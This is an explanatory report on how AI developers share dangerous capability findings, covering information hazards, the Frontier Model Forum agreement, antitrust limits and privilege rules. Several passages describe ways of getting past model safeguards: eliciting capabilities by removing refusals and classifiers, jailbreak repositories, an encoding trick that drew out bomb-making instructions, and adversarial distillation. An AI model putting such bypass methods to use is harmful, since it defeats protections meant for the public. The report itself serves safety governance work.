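# Controls on sharing dangerous capability findings among AI developers

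## What a dangerous capability finding contains and how it gets out

A dangerous capability finding is evidence that an AI model can do something that could cause large-scale harm, together with any methods or outputs that show it. Companies that build the most advanced models test whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into the computers that run a power grid. The results help them decide whether to release the model and with what safeguards. But a finding can itself do harm, because a reader with bad intentions may learn from it which model to use, or even how to use it. Developers still share some findings with rivals, governments and outside testers, who can act on them, and people who exchange documents sometimes send the wrong ones. Controls on sharing are the contracts, legal duties and access rules that make such mistakes less likely or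 limit the damage afterwards.

### How a developer arrives at a finding

A finding usually starts with a planned test called a dangerous capability evaluation. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting such tests (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), describes them as a key component of developers' safety policies. The tests take several forms. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. In a human uplift study, researchers compare people who attempt a task with the model's help with people who have only ordinary tools such as internet search. In red-teaming, specialists act as adversaries and try to get harmful behaviour out of the model.

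Ordinary use understates what a model can do, because developers train models to decline harmful requests and add filters called classifiers. Testers therefore try to bring out the model's full ability, a process called elicitation. They may query a version of the model that does not refuse, switch off the classifiers, give the model tools or train it further on the task. Queries without refusals or classifiers give evaluators a better idea of the upper bound on a dangerous capability, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

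*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites work in which advanced language models surpassed PhD-level experts at helping to develop virology laboratory protocols. It also names Anthropic's Claude Mythos among models that are increasingly able to carry out cyberattacks on their own. Other findings are less definite. Some developers have warned only that they could not rule out harmful biological, chemical or cyber capabilities in their models.

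A finding can also come from an incident after release. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions a system that gave bomb-making instructions when users put the request in an unusual encoding, a weakness that was discovered only after the system was public. Findings can also come from near-misses. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from the industry non-profit through which leading developers share safety and security information, points out that many anomalies fall below the threshold for mandatory reporting. It recommends that developers share these voluntarily, so much early evidence may pass between companies under private agreements.

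### The layers of a finding

A single evaluation report can contain the fact that a model has a capability, the measured result, the method used to elicit the capability, and the harmful output itself. Each part carries a different information hazard, so whether a finding is dangerous to share depends on which parts are shared.

In *Information Hazards*, a philosopher's catalogue of the harms that knowledge can do, Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and may cause harm or help someone cause it. He sorts these hazards by the form the information takes. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared person needs, even without detailed data. An attention hazard arises when someone points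 to ideas or data that are already public, because an adversary faces countless ways to do harm and gains a lot from learning which are promising.

The bare fact that a model has a dangerous capability is both an idea hazard and an attention hazard. "This model can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software" contains no instructions, but a would-be attacker learns from it that the model is worth the effort, and a rival laboratory learns that the goal is within reach. Bostrom observes that merely demonstrating that something is possible, as with the nuclear bomb, can raise the chance that someone else will manage it. Disclosure can't be undone, so a developer mainly controls when the fact comes out and who hears it first. Heavy-handed secrecy can also backfire, because Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable.

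McCaslin and colleagues want a report of the measured result to state the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the scores with their uncertainty, and how people did on the same tasks. Outsiders need these details to judge the claim, but a hostile reader could use them to compare models and pick the most capable or the least protected. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) therefore divides the results by audience. Benchmark accuracy and an overall risk level can usually be made public, while detailed interpretation stays within trusted networks of government agencies, researchers and other developers. Even the model's name may need to be withheld if the results show that it has an exploitable weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. McCaslin and colleagues instead suggest that the developer leave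 the sensitive details out of its public report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that body.

Experts disagree most openly about sharing the methods used to elicit a capability. Someone who learns how testers got a capability out of one model may be able to repeat the steps on that model, and perhaps on others. The 2025 Singapore Consensus treats some research on capability assessment as an area of mutual interest but warns that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities "could be sensitive to share". However, a low score means little if readers can't tell whether the model was weak or the testers gave up early, so McCaslin and colleagues want reports to describe elicitation in sufficient detail. The Frontier Model Forum would keep such details within trusted networks, though it concedes that many experts would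 publish them. As a compromise, it would publish the hours of effort, or broad principles such as the use of tools, and withhold the rest. Instructions for exploiting a specific model go into a stricter, private tier, open only to those who need them to act. They can circulate more widely once the developer has fixed the weakness, or after a preset period such as twelve months.

The harmful output is what the model produced when the test succeeded, such as working attack code. It is a data hazard. Someone who has the output needs neither the model nor the method, so restricting access to the model no longer helps. Most readers of an evaluation don't need the output. For biology benchmarks, the Frontier Model Forum recommends publishing one sample question with the hazardous details redacted. Software flaws are a partial exception, because the maker of a flawed program needs the details to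 fix it.

In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, a proposal for an early warning system, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) argue that defenders have time to prepare as long as malicious actors either do not know that a capability exists or cannot get access to a system that has it. By that reasoning, the effect of a leak depends on what it contains. A leak of the bare fact or the measured result reveals that the capability exists but does not give malicious actors access to it. A leaked method also makes access easier if the model is already on the market and only its safeguards keep the capability out of reach. A leaked output removes both protections, because malicious actors can use it without access to the system.

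### What silence costs

Keeping a finding secret withholds it from people who could help as well as from people who might misuse it. Bostrom says explicitly that he does not weigh the harms he lists against the benefits of information. O'Brien and colleagues, who interviewed 66 experts from government, industry, civil society and academia, describe some of those benefits. A government that was told of a finding could check whether the electricity grid needs hardening, or order tests of comparable models to see how widespread the capability is. Companies that make DNA to order could improve their screening. Security firms could use the model itself to find and patch flaws in critical infrastructure, and other developers could check their own models.

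Defenders cannot begin this work until the discoverer shares the finding. The delay matters because the cost of training a model of a given ability keeps falling, so cheaper models may later do what only the leading ones can do today. Secrecy gives defenders more time, but that time is wasted if none of them know about the finding.

A helpful reader may need a hazardous layer of the finding. A ministry can probably plan with just the bare fact and a credible measurement. A rival developer checking whether its own model has the same ability may well need the method, since a test without the right elicitation can miss the ability. Member firms of the Frontier Model Forum have shared sensitive material, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. This includes repositories of jailbreaks, which are techniques for defeating a model's safeguards,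 and information on "capabilities of concern", one of the categories in their agreement. Sharing with governments leaves more to the developer's discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines the policy of one developer that undertakes only to "aim to share relevant information" with the authorities when a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The developer decides for itself what to include.

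A developer that has sent a rival the wrong file and could not contain the damage has good reason to send less next time. The Frontier Model Forum's 2026 brief warns that information sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear legal liability or competitive loss.

### Routes of accidental disclosure

An inadvertent disclosure is the accidental release of information to someone the holder did not mean to give it to, as opposed to theft or a deliberate leak. It can happen in at least four ways, which leave the holder in quite different positions.

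A sender with a valid agreement and the right recipient can still send too much, for example by including an extra attachment or a spreadsheet with hidden columns. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the UK's data protection regulator issued guidance on finding hidden rows, columns and metadata after several high-profile breaches. When a sender overshares in this way, it knows who has the material, and the recipient already owes some duty of confidence. Whether that duty covers material sent by mistake depends on the wording of the agreement.

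Material can also go to the wrong recipient. *Staff mistakes plague healthcare cybersecurity*, a Becker's Hospital Review summary of Verizon's annual study of data breaches, lists "misdelivery" among the most common errors in healthcare. Pinsent Masons attributes 10% of the cyber incidents it handled in 2024 to misdirected communications. The holder can often identify the recipient from the address, but may have no contract with them.

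When someone publishes a finding by accident, there may be no list of recipients. If a document store is left open to the internet or a draft is released too early, anyone may have read or copied the contents before the holder notices. Draft material about Claude Mythos got out this way.

The last route is through a contractor or tester. Scale AI, a contractor to Google, Meta and xAI, managed client projects in public Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that Business Insider found 85 such documents, including at least seven confidential instruction manuals for Google. The files held project instructions and training data, so the case illustrates the route but is not a leak of a capability finding. Outside evaluators can hold more dangerous material. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators with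 deep access can learn about a model's harmful capabilities and ways around its safeguards, and that those who work for several developers could unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. They consider leaks by evaluators unlikely, and think developers can probably manage the risk with measures such as non-disclosure agreements, temporary accounts and audit trails.

Theft, whistleblowing and deliberate publication by a developer differ from all of these because somebody chooses to take or release the material. A thief takes it against the holder's will, and a whistleblower releases it to expose something. The recipient of a misdirected email has typically done nothing wrong and may be willing to help, whereas a thief has reason to hide.

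Accidents also cause fewer breaches than intrusions do, at least for data in general. In Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), system intrusion accounts for 61% of breaches and miscellaneous errors for 8%, down from 25% in 2024. Those figures cover many industries and many kinds of data, so they are at best a rough guide to how capability findings would get out, since far fewer people handle them.

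### The case of Developers A and B

In a hypothetical case, Developer A tests a new model and finds a dangerous capability. Under a sharing agreement, it sends an evaluation report to Developer B, a competitor. The report states that the capability exists and gives the measured results, as A intended. An employee at A also mistakenly attaches an internal annex that describes the elicitation method. The annex contains no harmful output.

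Twelve people at B open the annex, and each now has a copy. One of them forwards it to a contractor who helps B with testing. There are now thirteen copies outside A, and A may have no agreement with the contractor.

Nobody has stolen anything, and nobody at B has acted in bad faith. Some of the twelve may not realise that the annex was shared by mistake, since it looks like ordinary supporting material for a report. B's evaluators could immediately try its method on their own model. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement lets recipients use shared information to inform their own safety evaluations, and if the agreement between A and B has a similar term, B could argue that it covers the annex too. By the time A notices the error, B may already have test results from A's method.

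## How developers share findings today and what competition law allows

Developers A and B in the example exchange their report under an agreement, and leading AI companies have had a real one since March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum, which runs it, has published what kinds of information it covers and what recipients may do with that information, but not the agreement's text, so outsiders don't know what happens after a mistake. The companies also sell rival products, and American competition law restricts what rivals may agree on and, to some extent, what they may tell each other.

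### The Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum began in July 2023 with a mandate to set up trusted and secure ways of sharing information about AI safety. In March 2025 it reported in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* that all its member firms had signed the agreement. It had spent about a year working out with the members' experts and lawyers what the firms could share and what legal protections they needed. In early attempts at sharing, the Forum had helped notify researchers at the other firms when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and when OpenAI published its threat intelligence reports.

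The Frontier Model Forum later named the companies in the pilot as Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list does not include SpaceXAI, the Elon Musk company that makes Grok, or any Chinese developer.

Shared information must fall into one of three categories. "Vulnerabilities" are weaknesses that compromise a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data. "Threats" are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it, and members can share who the attackers are and how they work. Most dangerous capability findings belong under "capabilities of concern", which include abilities related to chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous action. A finding's elicitation method may also count as a vulnerability if it shows how to get around a model's safeguards.

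The Forum's brief of May 2026 lists nine permitted uses.

| Permitted use | What a recipient may do with shared information |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improve threat detection and build up intelligence about attackers |
| Safe development of models | Adjust safety-specific training, for example with synthetic data that closes a known safety gap |
| Incident response | Prepare procedures and countermeasures for particular threats |
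| Model evaluations | Design safety and security tests, including benchmarks and red-teaming |
| Safeguards | Strengthen defences against known methods of attack |
| Safety research | Advance research and make independent evaluations possible |
| Safety guidance development | Write internal policies and compliance procedures on AI safety |
| Monitoring and detection systems | Spot anomalous behaviour, unauthorised access or possible misuse |
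| Vulnerability assessments | Find and fix weaknesses in the recipient's own systems |

All nine concern safety or security, and the Forum adds phrases such as "solely for safety and security purposes" to several of them. The line between safety and commercial uses is still somewhat unclear. A recipient may use shared information to fine-tune its model against a known safety gap, and better behavior usually also makes the model a better product.

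### Limits on use and limits on access

The nine permitted uses limit how people may use information they already hold, not who may have access to it. A similar list would bar Developer B from using A's elicitation method to make its next model more capable for paying customers, but it would let all twelve employees keep their copies of the annex.

Limits on use are hard to check. One developer can't see what another's engineers do with a technique once they have read about it, and an engineer may not remember months later where an idea came from. Limits on access are easier to check and enforce, because a log can record who opened a file and an administrator can remove someone's permission. But they don't stop an approved reader from misusing what they have read.

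In March 2025 the Forum restricted sharing to member firms, the only limit on access it has announced. Under such a rule, the employee at B who forwarded the annex to a contractor may have caused a breach, even if the contractor used it only for safety tests. That depends on whether the agreement treats a member's contractors as part of the member. The Forum has published nothing that settles this or specifies which employees of a member firm may see which information.

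### What the Forum reports from the first year

The Frontier Model Forum says the jailbreak repositories and other material its members shared have supported their efforts to make their models safer and more secure. It has also used the agreement to develop resources on dual-use prompts, requests that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. The resources include documents on emerging practice for how models should respond to these prompts, and datasets for testing the models.

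The Forum now plans to pilot voluntary sharing with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers. It also wants to distribute tools that are too hazardous to publish and to explore sharing with governments. Each addition would bring in more defenders, but also more recipients who could be sent the wrong file.

These are the Forum's own statements. Its two progress accounts give no count of exchanges and no example of a model that a member changed as a result, so an outsider has little to check. Nicholas Felstead, a lawyer who studies AI policy, also remarks in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) that very few details of how the members share information are public.

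The agreement's text is unpublished, so it is unknown who enforces it, whether a member that misuses information can be sued or expelled, and whether a recipient must return information that a member sent by mistake. The Forum says it has built legal and technical infrastructure for confidential exchange that protects intellectual property and ensures compliance with antitrust law. That infrastructure could include a duty to return information sent by mistake, but the Forum has not mentioned one.

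Developers also share findings with each other directly. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal evaluations on the other's public models and published the findings. Felstead considers the restriction to released models a possible shortfall. An exchange about unreleased models could warn a developer before launch, but it would show each company much more of its rival's plans.

### Sharing information about copied models

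A case from April 2026 shows how hard it is to separate safety from commercial interest. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together against Chinese actors who replicate their proprietary work. A common way to copy a model is adversarial distillation, in which someone sends the model a very large number of queries and trains another model on the answers, against the original developer's wishes.

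There is a safety argument for sharing information about attempts to copy a model by distillation. The copy may acquire dangerous capabilities without the original's safeguards. The query patterns that reveal an attempt resemble the indicators that cybersecurity teams already exchange, and would arguably fit the Forum's "threats" category. But distillation also lets a competitor sell a similar product without paying for the research, so a developer would want to stop it even if the copy were safe, and the same list of suspicious accounts serves both aims.

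What the three companies exchange and what they do afterwards are more useful tests than their purpose, since each could truthfully give security as its reason. A rival learns little about prices or product plans from a description of suspicious traffic, and each company can decide for itself which accounts to block. But if the three agreed on which customers to refuse, or on common terms of sale, they would be coordinating their business as well as warning each other.

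Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, declined to discuss the case with Semafor. He said only that the division monitors information sharing in AI and wants to ensure that companies follow the rules on it.

### Why exchanges between competitors can be unlawful

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements between companies "in restraint of trade". Courts treat some agreements as illegal per se and don't consider the companies' justification. Price fixing, market division and restrictions on output usually fall into this group. For most other agreements, courts apply the "rule of reason" and weigh the benefits to competition against the harm. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can both bring civil cases, but only the Department can bring criminal ones. State attorneys general and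 private plaintiffs can also sue, so a company that satisfies the federal agencies may still face a lawsuit.

Sharing sensitive information can cause competition problems even without a formal agreement because, as Felstead explains, it can lead to coordinated behaviour. Suppose that A learns that B will not release its next model until the summer. A can now delay its own release, or keep its prices up, without fear of losing customers to B. This is awkward for AI safety because many advocates of cooperation hope it will reduce the pressure to release quickly.

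Only some parts of a finding carry antitrust risk. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a legal analysis, compares sharing reports of vulnerabilities, malicious uses, incidents and defensive techniques to ordinary cybersecurity sharing. It treats discussions of model capabilities, release timing, training investment and deployment conditions as riskier. Felstead gives projected release dates and pricing plans as examples of sensitive material, and points out that a competitor with access to an unreleased model might infer this information.

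Architecture and training methods are sensitive because they show rivals how a developer builds its product and where it is investing. They are often trade secrets too, so a developer has its own reasons to leave them out of a capability report. A report can still include sensitive information by accident. The description of a test may mention the model's size or an unusual stage of training, and a footnote may give the planned launch date.

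The most dangerous parts of a finding are therefore not necessarily the most commercially sensitive. Working attack code is the most dangerous part, but a competitor could probably learn little from it about the developer's business. Disclosing only that an unreleased model has an advanced ability gives attackers no instructions, but rivals learn what will soon be on the market. A review for hazardous content could easily pass a report that a competition lawyer would stop, and vice versa.

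### Intermediaries, redaction and aggregation

An intermediary can lower the antitrust risk by filtering what competitors share with each other. A developer could send its full report to a body such as the Forum, whose staff would remove the commercial details and forward only what the other developers need. This helps only if the staff don't work for any of the recipients and actually withhold the rest.

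An intermediary that passes everything on gives developers little protection under competition law. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) mentions that the UK's competition authority opened an investigation in February 2026 into suspected information-sharing among large hotel chains through a shared data provider. The firm also finds that the outcome of American cases about pricing software depended on whether the software pooled competitors' non-public information. Those cases concern prices, not safety, but they suggest that courts and regulators will examine what information competitors share even when it passes through an intermediary.

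Redaction is the most practical measure for a single finding. Before sharing the finding with developer B, developer A can delete the launch date, the customer names and the description of the training run, and replace the product name with a neutral label. B can still learn which capability A found and how A tested for it. Some details, however, are useful both for safety and commercially. For example, B may need to know roughly how large A's model is to judge whether its own model is likely to have the same ability.

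Aggregation means combining results from several developers so that nobody can see which result belongs to whom. An intermediary might report that some members' models had passed a certain threshold in a biology test. A government could use that to judge how widespread a capability is. But with only six companies, a member that knows its own result can often guess the others'. An aggregate is also useless to a developer that has to repair a specific weakness.

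All three measures apply before anything reaches a competitor, so they can also catch mistakes. If A's staff had been required to submit every file to an intermediary for review, someone might have noticed the annex.

### Felstead's analysis and the cyber model

Felstead doubts that genuine safety collaboration would violate competition law. He thinks incident sharing, joint model development and tests of each other's models are unlikely to raise serious concerns, and that most such efforts would probably be lawful under the rule of reason. He worries that developers will hold back anyway, because a lawsuit or an investigation is expensive even for a company that wins.

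He is much more concerned about agreements to pause. He examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a dangerous capability evaluation, and other developers pause similar work when they learn of the result. There is little antitrust risk if each company decides for itself, because there is no agreement. But if the companies sign a contract to pause, a court might treat it as a restriction on output and condemn it per se. They would have a better argument for the rule of reason if an independent auditor used objective tests. A pause required by law would not violate antitrust law.

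Under a sharing agreement, one developer can tell another about a dangerous capability, and the recipient can decide on its own to delay a release. A clause that required the recipient to delay after every such report would make the delay a joint decision about output. Developers that want to reduce their risk under competition law should keep the duty to notify separate from any promise about what the recipient will do.

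Felstead's confidence in the rule of reason is open to an objection from an unnamed antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a collection of views that the business lobby published in November. The expert argues that agencies and courts should not weigh benefits outside competition, such as safety, against harm to competition, and that a Supreme Court decision on professional engineers arguably forbids it. On that view, a developer could not defend a harmful restriction merely by showing that it prevented a catastrophe. The objection applies most strongly to agreed pauses. A narrow exchange of technical warnings may do so little harm to competition that it needs no such defense.

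To remove the doubt, Felstead proposes copying the antitrust exemption in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Congress passed the Act with an expiry date, and it also protects shared material in other ways. The exemption lets private companies exchange "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures, or help each other against a cyber threat, if they do so for cybersecurity purposes. The Law Reform Institute has drafted an equivalent for AI. It would exempt exchanges of information or assistance about a frontier model risk "for the purpose of preventing, investigating, or mitigating" that risk. The Justice Department and the FTC could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. Felstead sees considerable merit in the draft because quick warnings are valuable for dangerous capabilities, as they are for cyber threats.

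He also considers the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which applies the rule of reason to joint research ventures. Ventures that notify the government are liable only for actual losses, instead of the triple damages that antitrust plaintiffs can usually claim. The Act probably already covers joint red-teaming and the exchange of technical benchmarks, but it would not cover agreed pauses, so he suggests a narrow amendment for pauses that are temporary, transparent and open to review.

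Neither statute fits accidental disclosure well. The proposed exemption depends on the purpose of an exchange, and someone who attaches the wrong file has no purpose in sharing it. The research act excludes exchanges about prices, marketing or distribution that the venture does not reasonably require, which would seem to include a launch plan attached by mistake. A single error is probably not an agreement under Section 1 in any case. The risk is greater if B adjusts its own launch in response to the information and A, knowing this, continues to send more. A competition lawyer would want B to stop reading and tell A, whether or not B also owes a duty of confidence.

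### The dispute of September 2026

The question became political on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow the development of the most advanced models. According to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), he acknowledged the antitrust problem and wrote that it would help if the US government mediated "or at least" enabled discussions between the companies. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that he favoured a limited antitrust exemption to let AI companies cooperate more closely on safety.

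Three days later, OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, took a different view. He said OpenAI saw no need for an antitrust waiver and had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks, as Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports. He cited the airline industry as a precedent for rivals helping each other on safety.

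Amodei and Lehane may not have disagreed as much as this suggests. Amodei was writing about the pace of development, where the legal risk is greatest. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that commitments to limit that pace can look like agreements between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing safe harbours offer only partial protection. Lehane was talking about coordination on safety in general and, as Infocom notes, gave no details of what the three companies were doing. If they were only exchanging findings and test methods, he was probably right that they needed no exemption. That is less certain if they were also discussing when to release models.

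Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the smaller AI developer Cohere, objected to the project itself. Infocom reports that he thought the leading laboratories' calls for stricter safety could help them preserve their lead, because they would set the rules and standards for everyone else. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson made a similar criticism, saying he was "deeply suspicious" of requests for an exemption and accusing the companies of "asking for barriers to entry", according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*.

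The objection also applies, to some extent, to a closed exchange of findings. Members learn about weaknesses that outsiders have to discover for themselves, and a smaller developer may look careless for missing a danger that nobody told it about. The Forum's plan to include other frontier companies would reduce this problem, though perhaps not for firms that it doesn't regard as frontier developers. Admitting everyone would make leaks of dangerous methods more likely. A group could share warnings and fixes widely but restrict hazardous details to fewer recipients. It would then need to justify its choice of those recipients by their ability to protect and use the details, not by their market position.

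A narrower proposal in Congress, from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Sharing information about model copying would therefore get the same protection as sharing information about biological threats. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence policy bill earlier in the year. According to Claims Journal, any AI proposal had a slim chance of passing before the end of 2026.

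### What officials and litigants have done since

Stanley Woodward, who oversees antitrust at the Justice Department, sounded more open than Ferguson. On 17 September he said the administration was considering whether to update its guidance on cybersecurity sharing to cover threats from AI. He offered a meeting to any frontier laboratory with a concern and said none had asked for one. That had apparently changed by 7 October. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

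In the 2014 joint statement that Woodward mentioned, the Department and the FTC explained that properly designed sharing of technical cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Similar guidance on AI could reassure developers that exchange jailbreaks or test results. Mondaq cautions that the 2014 statement doesn't necessarily settle questions about capabilities, release timing or the pace of development, and that agency guidance can't create a statutory exemption. Courts may find such guidance persuasive, but private plaintiffs can still sue.

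On 18 September four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which reduced the value of paid subscriptions. According to The Korea Times, they rely largely on the executives' public replies to Amodei's essay, and also on a July statement about competitive pressure signed by senior employees of several laboratories. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own. The case concerns the pace of development, not the exchange of findings, but it shows that plaintiffs can cite statements about safety as evidence of an agreement. Developers that share findings therefore have reason to record what they exchanged and to show that each decided separately how to respond.

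Most of the experts whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance. One pointed out that industries have often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Two mentioned the business review letter as a form of guidance. In such a letter, the Justice Department tells a company whether it intends to challenge a specific plan. Felstead had also suggested these letters, and thought developers might be avoiding them because the Department can decline to state its intentions, which would leave developers more uncertain than before.

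The agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, a blog commentary, says that they began a public inquiry into a replacement in February 2026, closed the comment period in May, and had issued no replacement by the time of writing. The old guidelines presumed some collaborations lawful, for instance those whose participants together held no more than 20% of the market. Felstead doubts that this threshold would help the leading AI developers.

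*DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) describes a nine-page memo that the Justice Department published on 3 December 2026. The memo covers companies' internal controls and how prosecutors will judge them, and the article does not mention exchanges between competitors. A developer that wants an official answer about sharing findings can still ask the Department for a business review. Even a favourable letter would state only the Department's present intention and would not stop the FTC, a state or a private plaintiff from bringing a case.

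## Non-waiver agreements and the privilege they protect

Sending a report to Developer B may cause trouble for Developer A in a later lawsuit, even if competition law allows it. In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, which is called discovery, and can subpoena them from outsiders. Privilege is the legal right to keep certain communications, chiefly those with lawyers, out of evidence. A holder who discloses protected material can lose the protection, which is called waiver. In a non-waiver agreement, the parties agree that a disclosure between them does not give up privilege or other protection. Such agreements are familiar in litigation, but no AI developer is known to have published one for sharing findings.

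### Why a developer's lawyers fear waiver

Suppose A's lawyers write a memo on whether the law requires A to report its finding, and A sends the memo to B along with the evaluation report. A year later, people harmed by the model sue A and ask for the memo. A refuses because it is legal advice. The plaintiffs answer that A showed it to a competitor, so it is no longer confidential. If the judge agrees, the plaintiffs get the memo. They may also ask for other legal advice on the same subject that A never shared. Extending the waiver to that advice is called subject matter waiver.

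Sending the memo to a government agency carries a similar risk. A developer might want to show its legal analysis to a regulator and still withhold it from private plaintiffs. Lawyers call this selective waiver, and most federal appeals courts to consider it have rejected it.

### Which parts of a finding can be privileged

Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to seek or give legal advice. Work-product protection covers material that a party or its lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit. In a file about a capability finding, privilege would cover the lawyers' memo and an engineer's email answering their questions. If the lawyers ordered extra tests because they expected a lawsuit over the model, the test records might be work product.

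A plain evaluation result is usually neither a privileged communication with a lawyer nor work product prepared for litigation. A developer would test its model before release even if no lawyer had asked, and copying a lawyer into the email does not turn the result into legal advice. The Supreme Court also held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that attorney-client privilege covers what a client tells a lawyer but not the underlying facts. A plaintiff could therefore ask the developer's staff what the model scored, though not what they told counsel about it.

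Plaintiffs can generally demand an ordinary evaluation report whether or not the developer has shared it. Sharing the report waives no privilege, because it had none, but it gives plaintiffs a second company to subpoena. A judge can still restrict who sees a hazardous document during a case, whether or not the document is privileged. A non-waiver clause would therefore protect the legal commentary around a finding, but rarely the score, the method or the harmful output.

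### The test for accidental disclosure

Federal Rule of Evidence 502, in force since 2008, limits waiver in certain settings. The U.S. District Court for the District of Utah's *Making A Clawback Agreement Effective Against Third Parties* reprints the rule with a note by the judicial committee that prepared it. Courts had disagreed about mistakes. A few held that any accidental disclosure waived the privilege, and a few that only an intentional one did. Most found a waiver only if the holder had been careless and slow to ask for the document back. The committee chose this middle position. Under Rule 502(b), a disclosure is not a waiver if it meets three conditions:

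1. The disclosure was inadvertent.
2. The holder took reasonable steps to prevent it.
3. The holder promptly took reasonable steps to rectify the error.

The rule does not define "reasonable". According to the committee, a judge may consider how many documents the holder had to review and how little time it had. Screening software or an efficient system of records may count in the holder's favour. The holder need not recheck everything it has sent, but it must follow up obvious signs of a mistake. The litigators Boehning and Toal (2013) thought this part of the rule had been only moderately successful, because judges can still disagree about what precautions are enough.

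A holder that fails the test loses protection for the disclosed document, but not for everything related to it. Under Rule 502(a), a waiver extends to undisclosed material only if the waiver was intentional, the undisclosed material concerns the same subject as the disclosed material, and fairness requires considering them together. The committee concluded that an accidental disclosure can never meet this standard.

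Both provisions apply only to disclosures in a federal proceeding or to a federal office or agency. No lawsuit is necessary if the recipient is an agency, so A could rely on Rule 502(b) if it accidentally attached the lawyers' memo to a report for a federal regulator. It could not do so if it made the same mistake in an email to B or to a foreign government's AI institute. For mistakes in state court proceedings, Rule 502(c) generally requires federal courts to apply whichever law, state or federal, better protects the privilege, unless the state court has already ruled on waiver.

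### Court orders and party agreements

Clawback is the return of privileged documents handed over by mistake in litigation. Parties often arrange it in advance because a large case may involve millions of documents, too many to check without error. Under Rule 502(e), an agreement about the effect of disclosure in a federal proceeding binds only the parties who signed it, unless a court adopts it in an order. Rule 502(d) lets a federal court order that a disclosure connected with the case before it does not waive privilege. Such an order also prevents outsiders from claiming waiver in any other federal or state proceeding.

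The Utah court gives an example of an effective order. The sender demands the document back in writing and, within five business days, explains why it is privileged. The recipient must immediately return all copies and delete electronic versions. If the recipient objects within five business days, the judge examines the document privately, and neither side may use it in the lawsuit until the judge decides. The court contrasts this order with weaker provisions that parties have proposed, such as a promise only to return privileged documents produced by mistake. The sender may get the document back under such a promise, but someone outside the case can still argue that the privilege is lost.

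Boehning and Toal describe a dispute in which a clawback order protected privilege without proof of reasonable precautions. A bankruptcy trustee named Rajala sued the law firm McGuireWoods, which asked for the order early in the case. Rajala objected that the firm would hand over piles of unreviewed documents and leave him to sort them, but the court issued the order in 2010. Two years later, Rajala accidentally produced a privileged document, and the firm used it to question a witness. The firm argued that he had not taken reasonable precautions. The court ruled that the privilege survived and that he did not have to prove he had taken precautions, because the order had replaced the test in Rule 502(b).

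It is less clear whether a Rule 502(d) order can cover documents that a party discloses on purpose. In *Potomac Electric Power v. United States*, the court refused to let the company claw back intentional disclosures. McGuireWoods' *How Does a Rule 502(d) Order Work?* reports that some litigants obtain orders that let an opponent keep privileged documents it received deliberately, while forbidding anyone else to claim a waiver. The firm thinks this stretches the rule's wording but presumes other courts may respect such orders as a courtesy. The limit would matter to AI developers even if they were in litigation, since they share most findings on purpose.

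### Two companies with no lawsuit pending

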